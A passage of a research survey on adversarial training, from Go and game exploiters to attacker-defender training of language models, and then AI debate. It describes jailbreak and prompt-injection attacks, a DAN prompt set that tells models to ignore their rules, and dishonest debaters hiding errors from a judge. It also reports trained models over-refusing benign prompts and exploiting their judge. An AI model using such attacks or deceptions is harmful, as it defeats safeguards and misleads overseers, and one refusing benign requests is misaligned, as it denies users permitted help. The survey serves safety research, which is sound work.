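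Neither adversary was good at Go, and a human amateur could beat both. The ring attack, known as the cyclic attack, also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the Timbers exploiter won 65% of games when the replica searched 800 positions per move.

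KataGo was not designed to be robust, so the obvious next step was to defend it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new adversaries against each:

- **Training on known positions.** KataGo's developer began a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with ring-shaped groups.
- **Repeated attack and defense.** Over nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games until its results leveled off. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.
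- **A different neural network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the type of network was causing the flaw.

The defenses worked against the attacks they were built for. After training on known positions, KataGo never lost to the original cyclic adversary. Further training against the defended program then brought that adversary's win rate back up to 92%, using 8% of the defense's computing power. Several other new attacks also succeeded.

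| Defense | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic attack by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic attack by the final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from capturing one back. The newly trained adversary used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it attacked. Cyclic attacks also beat the vision transformer, so the convolutional network was not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against its equal may never explore positions like these.

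The nine rounds also show that an agent can look robust only because the search for an adversary failed. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against. A developer who had stopped after one of those rounds might have concluded that KataGo was now robust. But the ninth adversary beat all the earlier versions too, even when those versions searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three adversaries had got stuck during training and that the versions they failed to beat were no more robust than the last one.

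### Training against a population

If training against one opponent leaves blind spots, training against many different opponents might remove them. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested this in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They trained each agent either by self-play or against a population whose members differed only in their random starting weights. They then froze the agent and trained new attackers against it.

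In a zero-sum version of laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outperform agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million. When the agents trained against a population of 80 opponents instead, attackers needed almost twice as many steps, but on average they still eventually outperformed the agents. This defense also required about 80 times as much training as self-play, because every opponent trained for as long as the agent did.

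The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only the defending player knows which one matters. Training against just two opponents made the agent much more robust, and adding more made no clear difference. Attackers had to train for at least as long as the agent before they outperformed it. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, while laser tag allows more variation.

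Simple Push also shows how an irrelevant feature can create a weakness. Attacks on self-play agents failed until the researchers let the players send each other symbols. The symbols had no effect on the game, and an optimal player would ignore them. Attacks succeeded with a vocabulary of 50 symbols but not with fewer than 25.

A second test used a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, using a version of double oracle to find good moves it would otherwise overlook. DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, adjusted to reduce the effect of luck. The researchers then trained three exploiters against it. The table gives their win rates, where 50% would mean the players were equal.

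| Exploiter | Against DORA | Against DORA with extra search for moves |
|---|---|---|
| DORA's own networks, relearning only how to judge positions | 65.7% | 60.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 77.0% | not tested |
| DORA's own networks, relearning judgments and moves | 90.5% | 85.8% |

The agent is the same in every row, so the difference between 65.7% and 90.5% comes from the exploiter. A developer who had tried only the weakest exploiter would have thought DORA much harder to exploit than it is. Even 90.5% is a lower bound on what a true best response would achieve. Bakhtin and colleagues add that such results are not necessarily surprising, because beating a fixed agent is much easier than being hard to exploit. The exploiter doesn't have to keep its own moves unpredictable.

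The least encouraging results for populations come from the fighting game Street Fighter II. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) first reported them, and Ding's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports them again. The researchers trained agents with several methods, including a league like AlphaStar's, then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. Each table cell gives the results for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

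| Training method | Training steps, millions | Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Practice against the built-in opponent only | not given | not given | 99% / 99% |

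In independent learning, two agents train against each other's current versions. The league agent on the left had an Elo rating 600 points higher than the independently trained one, but the exploiter won almost as often against it. On the right, the exploiter did slightly better against the league agent. The results varied by up to five points among three runs, so they don't show that the league made agents less exploitable than independent training did. Human players could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by blocking and using well-timed low kicks.

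The Street Fighter result is weaker evidence against leagues than it first appears. When an exploiter can train without limit and ends up winning nine games in ten against every opponent, its final win rates can't differ much between methods. Czempin and Gleave's measure, the amount of training an attacker needs, might have separated the methods better. The league was also smaller than AlphaStar's, with one main agent and three exploiters for each side, and it had no human games to learn from. The result therefore can't establish how exploitable AlphaStar was.

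### Overfitting, cycling and blocked searches

An agent that does well against the exploiters it trained against but badly against a new one may have failed in different ways, and each can be tested separately.

| Failure | How to detect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to known exploiters | The agent beats its training exploiters, but the same search method soon finds a new one that wins | KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense |
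| Cycling among strategies | The agent loses to older opponents that earlier versions could beat | Rock-paper-scissors agents that respond only to the latest opponent |
| Making the search harder | The training attack fails, but a slightly different search succeeds | Image classifiers trained against single-step attacks |

KataGo's final version beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, because its training data still included games from each of them, so its failure was not cycling. But the same method still produced a new winning adversary with little compute. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general. Tseng and colleagues note that the variations look minor to people, who find all of them about equally easy to defend against.

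A blocked search is harder to identify in games. If an exploiter stops improving, the agent may be strong or hard to search, or the exploiter's training may have gone wrong. In laser tag, attackers of self-play agents got worse on average after about 20 million steps, while attackers of population-trained agents kept improving, so after 50 million steps the self-play agents looked more robust. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an attacker against self-play agents may be less stable. Their experiment doesn't show that self-play had favored agents that disrupt an attacker's learning, and neither do the Go, Diplomacy or Street Fighter results. The evidence that training can make an agent hard to search comes from image classifiers.

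A useful check is to test the agent with an attack found on another model. Tramèr and colleagues did this with images, and the ninth Go adversary provided a similar check when it beat versions of KataGo that had seemed robust. Such an attack does not depend on a search against the agent being tested, so the agent cannot defend against it just by disrupting that search.

### Would better exploiters solve the problem?

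One defense of best-response training is that these failures come from weak exploiters, not from the objective, and evidence from image classification supports it. Training against a seven-step attack instead of a one-step attack, or just adding a random start to the one-step attack, turned a model with no robustness into one that withstood strong attacks about half of the time. The exact checks on small networks confirmed that this kind of robustness can be real.

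Results in games also provide some support. Larger populations made laser tag agents slower to exploit, two opponents were enough in Simple Push, and adding exploiters to AlphaStar's league made it more robust. The nine rounds of attack and defense also partially protected KataGo. At shallow search depths, the newly trained adversary learned to beat the defended version even faster than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended one, but the defended version was harder to attack at greater depths.

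But making exploiters more varied is difficult. All nine adversaries in the Go series used some form of the cyclic attack, so KataGo trained on many examples of one kind of attack. The gift attack came from a separate adversary that started from an early stage of training to encourage exploration. Opponents that differ only in their random starting weights may all find the same weakness.

More variety also does not always help. Tramèr and colleagues tried to prevent the degenerate solution by adding attack images generated with other, fixed models, whose strength the model in training could not affect. With two such models, the highest error rate under attacks generated with unfamiliar models fell from 40.8% to 34.0%. Adding a third lowered it only to 33.4%. They conclude that the main benefit came from separating the attacker from the model in training, and that diversity added little. The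 models trained this way were still vulnerable to random-start and multi-step attacks by attackers who could calculate their gradients.

Another approach is to search for weaknesses without training an exploiter, which could find some that reinforcement learning misses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for varied game situations in which a fixed agent plays badly, and works with any type of agent. To exploit these weaknesses, an opponent would still need a way to bring those situations about.

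Outside zero-sum games, a stronger exploiter can be less informative. Lauffer and colleagues tested several trained agents in a coin game in which players can't see each other. An ordinary adversary reduced every agent's score to zero by refusing to collect any coins, so the test could not distinguish good agents from bad ones. Adversaries whose play had to make sense with some possible partner revealed differences between the agents, and agents trained against such adversaries were the most robust.

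The remaining difficulty is the amount of computing power the defense takes, since the defender has to prepare for every strategy and the attacker needs only one that works. In laser tag, using 80 times the computing power on the defense less than doubled the attacker's training time. Czempin and Gleave argue that the defense can still be worthwhile if the developer controls access to the agent and limits how many games an attacker can play against it. They expect the defense to stop many attackers with few resources, but not a nation-state.

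## Is training a language model to resist attack a zero-sum game?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and some users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. Red teaming means searching for jailbreaks so that developers can train the model to resist them. Like KataGo, a model that has learned to resist known attacks may still fall to a new one. Several groups therefore train an attacker and a defender together, so that the attacks change as the defense improves.

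An equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent only in two-player zero-sum games, so it matters whether the attacker and the language model are playing one. Two papers presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, give opposite answers.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat the game as zero-sum. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both sides:

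1. As the attacker, the model receives a harmful or benign request and rewrites it. A harmful request should end up looking innocent, and a benign one should end up looking harmful.
2. As the defender, the same model answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
3. A separate classifier decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
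4. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains, apart from bonuses for using the right format and for keeping harmful requests harmful and benign ones benign.

The theory behind the method uses a simpler game. A judge gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), which is −1 if the answer is harmful and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The objective is:

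min over attackers of max over defenders of the average of r(x, y)

Theorem 1 of the paper states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof is by contradiction. If the equilibrium defender gave a harmful answer to some prompt, an attacker could send only that prompt and hold the defender to −1, so the defender's equilibrium payoff would be −1. But a defender that refused everything would get at least 0, so the original defender would not be playing a best response, as equilibrium requires.

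The proof assumes that a refusal is safe and scores zero, so a defender that refuses everything also satisfies the guarantee. If even one prompt has no safe answer that scores above zero, refusing everything is also an equilibrium strategy. The attacker can send only that prompt, and neither side then gains by changing its strategy. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Self-RedTeam, proves a similar result for games that score only safety.

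Payoffs in the game are also only average scores, and a language model's replies are partly random. Suppose the defender's equilibrium payoff is 0, and the defender answers some prompt with an excellent safe reply half the time and a harmful one the other half. If the scores average to 0, the attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, so the equilibrium can hold even though half the replies to it are harmful.

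### Why Self-RedTeam includes benign prompts

To discourage blanket refusal, half of the requests in Self-RedTeam's training are benign, and the defender loses points for refusing them. The score has one part for harmfulness and one for refusal. If each part is worth 1 point, the defender's total is:

| Defender's answer | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless answer | 0 | 2 |
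| Harmful answer | −2 | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that refuses only the harmful prompts averages 2.

This changes the game the theorem applies to. Liu and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds if every defender must follow the rule "do not refuse benign prompts". But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the rule forbids. The proof would still work if it assumed that some permitted defender is safe against every prompt, such as one that refuses exactly the harmful ones.

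### Self-RedTeam's results

Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the models on 14 benchmarks: 11 use fixed prompts, and three adapt their attacks to the model. Four of the models had already had ordinary safety training. Of these, the three Qwen models improved on all nine measures of resistance to harmful prompts, and the Llama model improved on eight.

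The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 95% in successful attacks. The largest relative reductions were on plain harmful requests, which the models mostly refused even before training. On one such test, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The relative reduction was smaller against an attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation. That attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 88% of the time before training and 80% afterward.

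To see what self-play contributed, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns show how often the model gave a harmful answer to disguised harmful requests from HarmBench and WildJailbreak, two collections of test prompts. The last column is the model's win rate against GPT-4o on general instructions.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Benign prompts answered | General win rate |
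|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 86.4% | 99.2% | 33.4% |
| Fixed prompts | 13.2% | 59.4% | 98.5% | 22.9% |
| Self-play | 7.6% | 31.8% | 94.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed prompts and ordinary conversation | 15.9% | 56.6% | 99.2% | 35.6% |
| Self-play and ordinary conversation | 16.1% | 48.9% | 97.9% | 34.9% |

Self-play alone made the model much safer than fixed prompts did, but both kinds of training made its general answers worse. Adding examples of ordinary conversation, as the full method does, restored the quality of the answers but removed much of the safety gain. With those examples, self-play was no better than fixed prompts on HarmBench, although it still helped on WildJailbreak. Self-play helped the 14-billion-parameter model on both benchmarks.

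Self-play produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

### Gibberish and swapped rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker and defender are not exact opponents. A good defender should answer benign requests helpfully and meet harmful ones with a "deflection", a safe reply that still engages with the subject. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. The attacker may learn this easier task instead, leaving the defender with little practice against real jailbreaks.

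Their method, AdvGame, gives the attacker a goal of its own. For a harmful request, it rewards the defender for deflecting and the attacker for getting an answer that complies. For a benign request, it rewards the defender for complying and the attacker for provoking a deflection. Here is how this could work for a harmful request, with replies scored from 0 to 9:

| Defender's reply | Defender's score | Attacker's score if zero-sum | Attacker's score in AdvGame |
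|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker gets the same reward for gibberish as for harmful instructions, while in AdvGame it gets no more for gibberish than for a failed attack. The two versions differ only because some replies, such as gibberish, neither comply nor deflect. If every reply either complied or deflected, swapping the rewards would amount to reversing them, and the game would be zero-sum again.

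The gibberish argument applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. Its classifier would probably label gibberish harmless and not a refusal. By the scores above, an attacker that provoked gibberish with a harmful prompt would get 0, compared with 2 for a harmful answer and −2 for a refusal, so a real jailbreak would still score higher. With benign prompts, the defender would get the full score for gibberish, since these scores don't measure whether an answer is useful. Self-RedTeam relies on the examples of ordinary conversation to keep answers useful.

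Paulus and colleagues also show that, in an idealized version of their game, the defender's best reply to a given prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. The attacker's rewards would then affect which prompts the defender trains on, but not the best reply to each one. In real training, the mix of prompts also affects the replies the defender learns, because the model can't learn a separate reply for every prompt. The attacker's choices also matter when a prompt is ambiguous, because the defender sees only the rewritten version and has to guess whether the original request was harmful.

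### Separate models

AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Paulus and colleagues chose this because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender, and because a model that has learned to refuse may also refuse to attack, which would leave the defender with nothing to learn from.

Self-RedTeam's records partly support the second point. Its attacker refused to write attacks about 25% of the time when the model was Llama 3.1, but less than 0.11% of the time with any of the Qwen models, so attacker refusals can't explain a difference between the two methods on Qwen. AdvGame's Llama experiments used an attacker whose tendency to refuse had already been removed.

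Liu and colleagues chose a shared model because it needs less memory and lets the model find its own blind spots. They also report that Llama's defenses improved despite the attacker's refusals.

### AdvGame's comparison

Paulus and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every row except the last shows the share of attacks that succeeded. DAN is a set of prompts that tell a model to ignore its rules. PAIR and GCG adapt their attacks to the model. PAIR writes ordinary sentences, while GCG uses the model's internal calculations to find text that may be unreadable.

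| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
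| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

AdvGame was much safer on Qwen, but its share of benign prompts answered was four percentage points lower. Its safety advantage disappeared against GCG, a kind of attack the method is not meant to cover. On Llama, Self-RedTeam did better on DAN, and both methods made the model answer far fewer benign prompts.

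The Llama comparison is less reliable. Liu and colleagues supplied their trained Self-RedTeam model for Qwen, but the AdvGame team had to train the Llama version itself from the published code. Liu and colleagues report that their Llama model answered 93.6% of benign WildJailbreak prompts, far more than the 72.8% in this comparison. The papers also use different judges, so their figures don't match exactly even for the original models.

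### Payoffs, judges and averaging

Besides its payoffs and separate models, AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its judge and in how it generates training data. Its judge compares two replies and picks the better one, because language models tend to be more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them. The judge is a general model, with 32 billion parameters in the Qwen experiments and 70 billion in the Llama ones, whereas Self-RedTeam used a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier. AdvGame also keeps a running average of each model's weights and uses the averaged models to write the attacks and replies for training.

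Paulus and colleagues changed some of these parts one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. They also tested a version that replaces learning from comparisons with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses numerical scores. This version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it keeps the swapped rewards and separate models.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
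| Attacker learns only the required format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

Averaging made the biggest difference on every test. Without it, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though it still had swapped rewards, separate models and a judge that compared replies.

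Training the attacker to attack hardly mattered on HarmBench, although it halved the failures on WildJailbreak. An attacker that learns only the format isn't trained on rewards for successful attacks, so those rewards can't have caused the low HarmBench result of 5.1%. Swapping out the zero-sum attacker might still be useful if it would have made training worse.

The GRPO version gives a rough idea of how much the remaining changes contributed. AdvGame improves on Self-RedTeam by 12.1 percentage points on HarmBench, of which the GRPO version accounts for only 1.9, and by 32.6 points on WildJailbreak, of which it accounts for 18.8. But these gains also include the effects of a different judge and of rewarding deflections instead of refusals. When Liu and colleagues gave Self-RedTeam a newer safety classifier, its HarmBench result improved from 16.1% to 14.2%, also 1.9 points.

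The parts interact, so their contributions can't be added up. Averaging helped the versions that learned from comparisons but made the GRPO version much worse, raising its HarmBench result from 14.9% to 33.6%.

None of the published tests changes only the payoffs. Running AdvGame with the attacker's reward set to the negative of the defender's, and everything else unchanged, would settle the disagreement. Until someone does this, AdvGame's results are good evidence for its training method as a whole but weak evidence that the zero-sum payoffs were the problem.

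The judge's scores can also mislead developers. When it scored replies separately, both models appeared to do better during training, but the defender did worse on the outside tests. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models learned to exploit the judge. Theorem 1 has the same limitation, since "safe" there means safe according to the reward model.

### Other attacker-defender training in 2026

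Other groups have used either self-play or separate models. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses self-play to have the model attack itself. *MAGIC* (2026) trains a separate attacker and defender in turns, freezing one while the other learns, and gives the defender equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker before joint training begins, so that the defender doesn't become too strong for the attacker to learn anything.

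The largest published example is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker using about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker specializes in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page or a file. It can try an attack on the defender several times before submitting it. It trains against a varied population of defenders so that it learns to look for each model's weaknesses.

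The rewards are usually not zero-sum. The attacker earns a reward if its attack succeeds and follows the rules about what a real attacker could change. It earns nothing for making the defender produce gibberish. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and completes its original task. If the defender stops working as soon as it sees a suspicious instruction, neither side earns a reward.

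GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It succeeded more often than human testers in a set of scenarios unlike those in its training. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues describe as the company's most robust model to date, though they say robustness is far from solved. The report shows that attacker-defender training with unequal rewards can work at a very large scale, but it doesn't compare unequal rewards with zero-sum ones.

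### Blanket refusal in trained models

Rewarding helpful answers doesn't guarantee that a model will stay helpful. Paulus and colleagues also tested LifelongSA, an earlier method that alternates between training an attacker and a separate defender. The table compares it with the Llama models above, though LifelongSA used the slightly older Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Harmful WildJailbreak prompts that succeeded | Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered |
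|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvGame | 6.4% | 69.9% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 1.5% | 45.6% |
| LifelongSA | 0.1% | 11.2% |

Safer models answered fewer benign prompts. A developer who looked only at the first column would choose LifelongSA, which refused almost nine out of ten benign prompts.

Paulus and colleagues blame AdvGame's result on a weak Llama attacker. They think it wrote too few benign prompts that looked like jailbreaks, so the defender got little practice in telling them apart from real jailbreaks. On another test, made up of harmless questions that contain alarming words, the share Llama answered rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so AdvGame did not make it more likely to refuse in general.

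La Malfa and colleagues propose ranking safety strictly above helpfulness. Among all defenders that never allow harm, the developer should choose the one that is most helpful in the benign situation where it helps least. A defender that refuses everything is still permitted, but it ranks below any equally safe defender that gives some help in every benign situation.

This objective can be very demanding when a defender can't tell harmful and benign situations apart. In what La Malfa and colleagues call a mosaic attack, someone splits a harmful request into questions that are each harmless on their own. Suppose the last question comes from an innocent user 999 times in 1,000 and completes a harmful plan once. A defender that sees only that question has to refuse all 1,000 users to guarantee that it never helps with the plan.

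They prove that no such defender can be both perfectly safe and helpful to the innocent users. Remembering a fixed number of recent prompts doesn't solve the problem in general, because the revealing question may have come earlier. A defender can do better by keeping a running summary of everything relevant to safety, but the number of possible states needed for a perfect summary may grow exponentially.

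La Malfa and colleagues trained separate attacker and defender components on top of three frozen language models. Both sides became stronger, and the defenders also improved against harmful goals absent from training.

### Adversaries with aims of their own

Real attackers seldom want a model to fail in every possible way. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) argues that defending against an attacker who does want that makes a model unnecessarily cautious. In the paper's example, someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more from making an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a yield sign than from causing many other errors.

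Their method, strategic training, assumes that the opponent has one of a set U of possible aims. For an opponent with aim u, let δᵤ be the change to image x that serves that aim best. With L for the error and y for the correct label, training chooses the classifier f that solves:

min over f of max over u in U of the average of L(y, f(x + δᵤ))

If U contains every possible aim, this is ordinary adversarial training. If U is smaller, the classifier doesn't have to resist attacks that no attacker is expected to want.

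In one test, Ehrenberg and colleagues assumed that the opponent gained only by making a classifier mistake an animal for a vehicle or the reverse. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | Strongest opponent with the expected aims | Opponent who wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
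| Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Strategic training did better on unaltered images and against the expected opponents, but worse against an opponent who wanted any error at all. The developer therefore has to be fairly sure what attackers want. Ehrenberg and colleagues tried mixing in some training against other opponents, which reduced the risk from a wrong assumption but also the benefit of a correct one.

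AdvGame's swapped rewards are based on a similar assumption, that an attacker with a harmful request wants a usable answer. That seems right for most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot. But a saboteur who wants to disable a company's assistant would be satisfied with gibberish, and a zero-sum attacker is a better model of that person.

### Opponents who want a profit

When language models negotiate or trade for their users, their opponents want to make money. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models against an opponent with only that aim. The opponent was GPT-5.2, with a prompt improved by an automatic search that repeatedly generated variants and kept those that earned the most. The search needed no judge or list of known attacks.

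In one of their four games, two players bargain over 100 points. Each loses 30 points if they reach a deal, so a deal leaves them with a combined profit of 40, and both get 0 if they don't agree. The table shows average profits over 20 games. The last column gives the target's profit after the researchers added rules based on its worst losses to its prompt.

| Target model | Opponent before search | Opponent after search | Target after search | Target with added rules |
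|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, the opponents earned about half of the available profit. Afterward, every target lost money on average, although it could have refused and lost nothing. The profits in the GPT-5.2 row add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies it made a deal in 13 of the 20 games and refused in the other seven.

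The opponents mostly used false deadlines, invented rules and misleading explanations of the scoring, and relied less on typical jailbreaks. A filter that looks for harmful content could miss these tactics.

A worst-case score would penalize bad deals but couldn't reward good bargaining. The opponent can always refuse to deal, so no strategy guarantees the target more than 0, and refusing every deal already guarantees 0. An opponent seeking a profit also needs a deal, so training against one gives the target an incentive to negotiate.

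The added rules made every target profitable on average, but this test used the same opponents that had caused the losses. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the rules also worked against new searches in most cases, though a minority needed further rounds of attack and defense. Even against the old opponents, the targets earned far less than the 20 points they would get from an even split. MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 1.55, barely more than it would have earned by refusing every deal.

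## Do debate and prover-verifier games reward honest answers?

Training a model to resist attack requires a judge that can recognize a bad answer. On hard tasks the judge can fail to do this, because checking the answer takes more skill or time than the judge has. One proposal is to have a second AI argue against the answer. If the two AIs play a game whose equilibrium is honest behavior, training them to be hard to exploit would also make them honest.

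### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training models by self-play on a zero-sum game. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject if the debaters can narrow their dispute to one simple point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One debater submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. They argue about smaller and smaller steps until the dispute depends on which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

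Irving and colleagues compare this to a result about computation. A judge alone can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which also includes questions without any short proof. In a first experiment, agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

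*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) connects debate to the worst-case guarantees of game theory. The first debater's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its claim, and the second debater's is the probability that the judge rejects it. If the claim is true and the protocol works, the first debater has a strategy that wins with at least a fixed probability, whatever the second debater does. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) adds that debaters can approach equilibrium by minimizing external regret, as poker solvers do.

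### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they had no solution to this problem.

Suppose, for example, that x is the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims is false. To win, the honest debater has to pick a range that contains a factor, and do so again each time the chosen range is divided, but it can do little better than guess. If one range in ten contains a factor at each step, a guesser picks correctly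 three times in a row in one debate out of 1,000.

This problem arises because real debaters can't compute the best response. Debaters with unlimited computing power could factor x, so the problem does not contradict the theorem about perfect debaters.

The doubly-efficient protocol avoids the problem by making debaters write out the entire argument in a form a human could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a significant sacrifice, because the debaters can no longer save work by arguing only about the disputed part.

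### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a different approach, in which the honest debater doesn't have to find the error. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate begins with the estimator's probability for the original claim, and each round then goes as follows:

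1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The rules work out what these probabilities imply for the current claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays.
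4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and the prover says this is too high. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims then imply 0.3, the prover gains 0.6 times the stakes for that round.

Suppose a dishonest prover presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, which correctly gives the original claim a probability of zero. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimator is off by at most 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the error.

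### What the theorem guarantees

The prover also earns a small reward at the start if its answer matches one drawn at random according to the estimator's probability. A good estimator can keep the prover's other gains close to zero, so a dishonest prover earns little beyond this reward, which it gets only about as often as its answers are right.

Let d be the number of levels of subclaims, p the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and ρ a number that measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. The main theorem has two parts:

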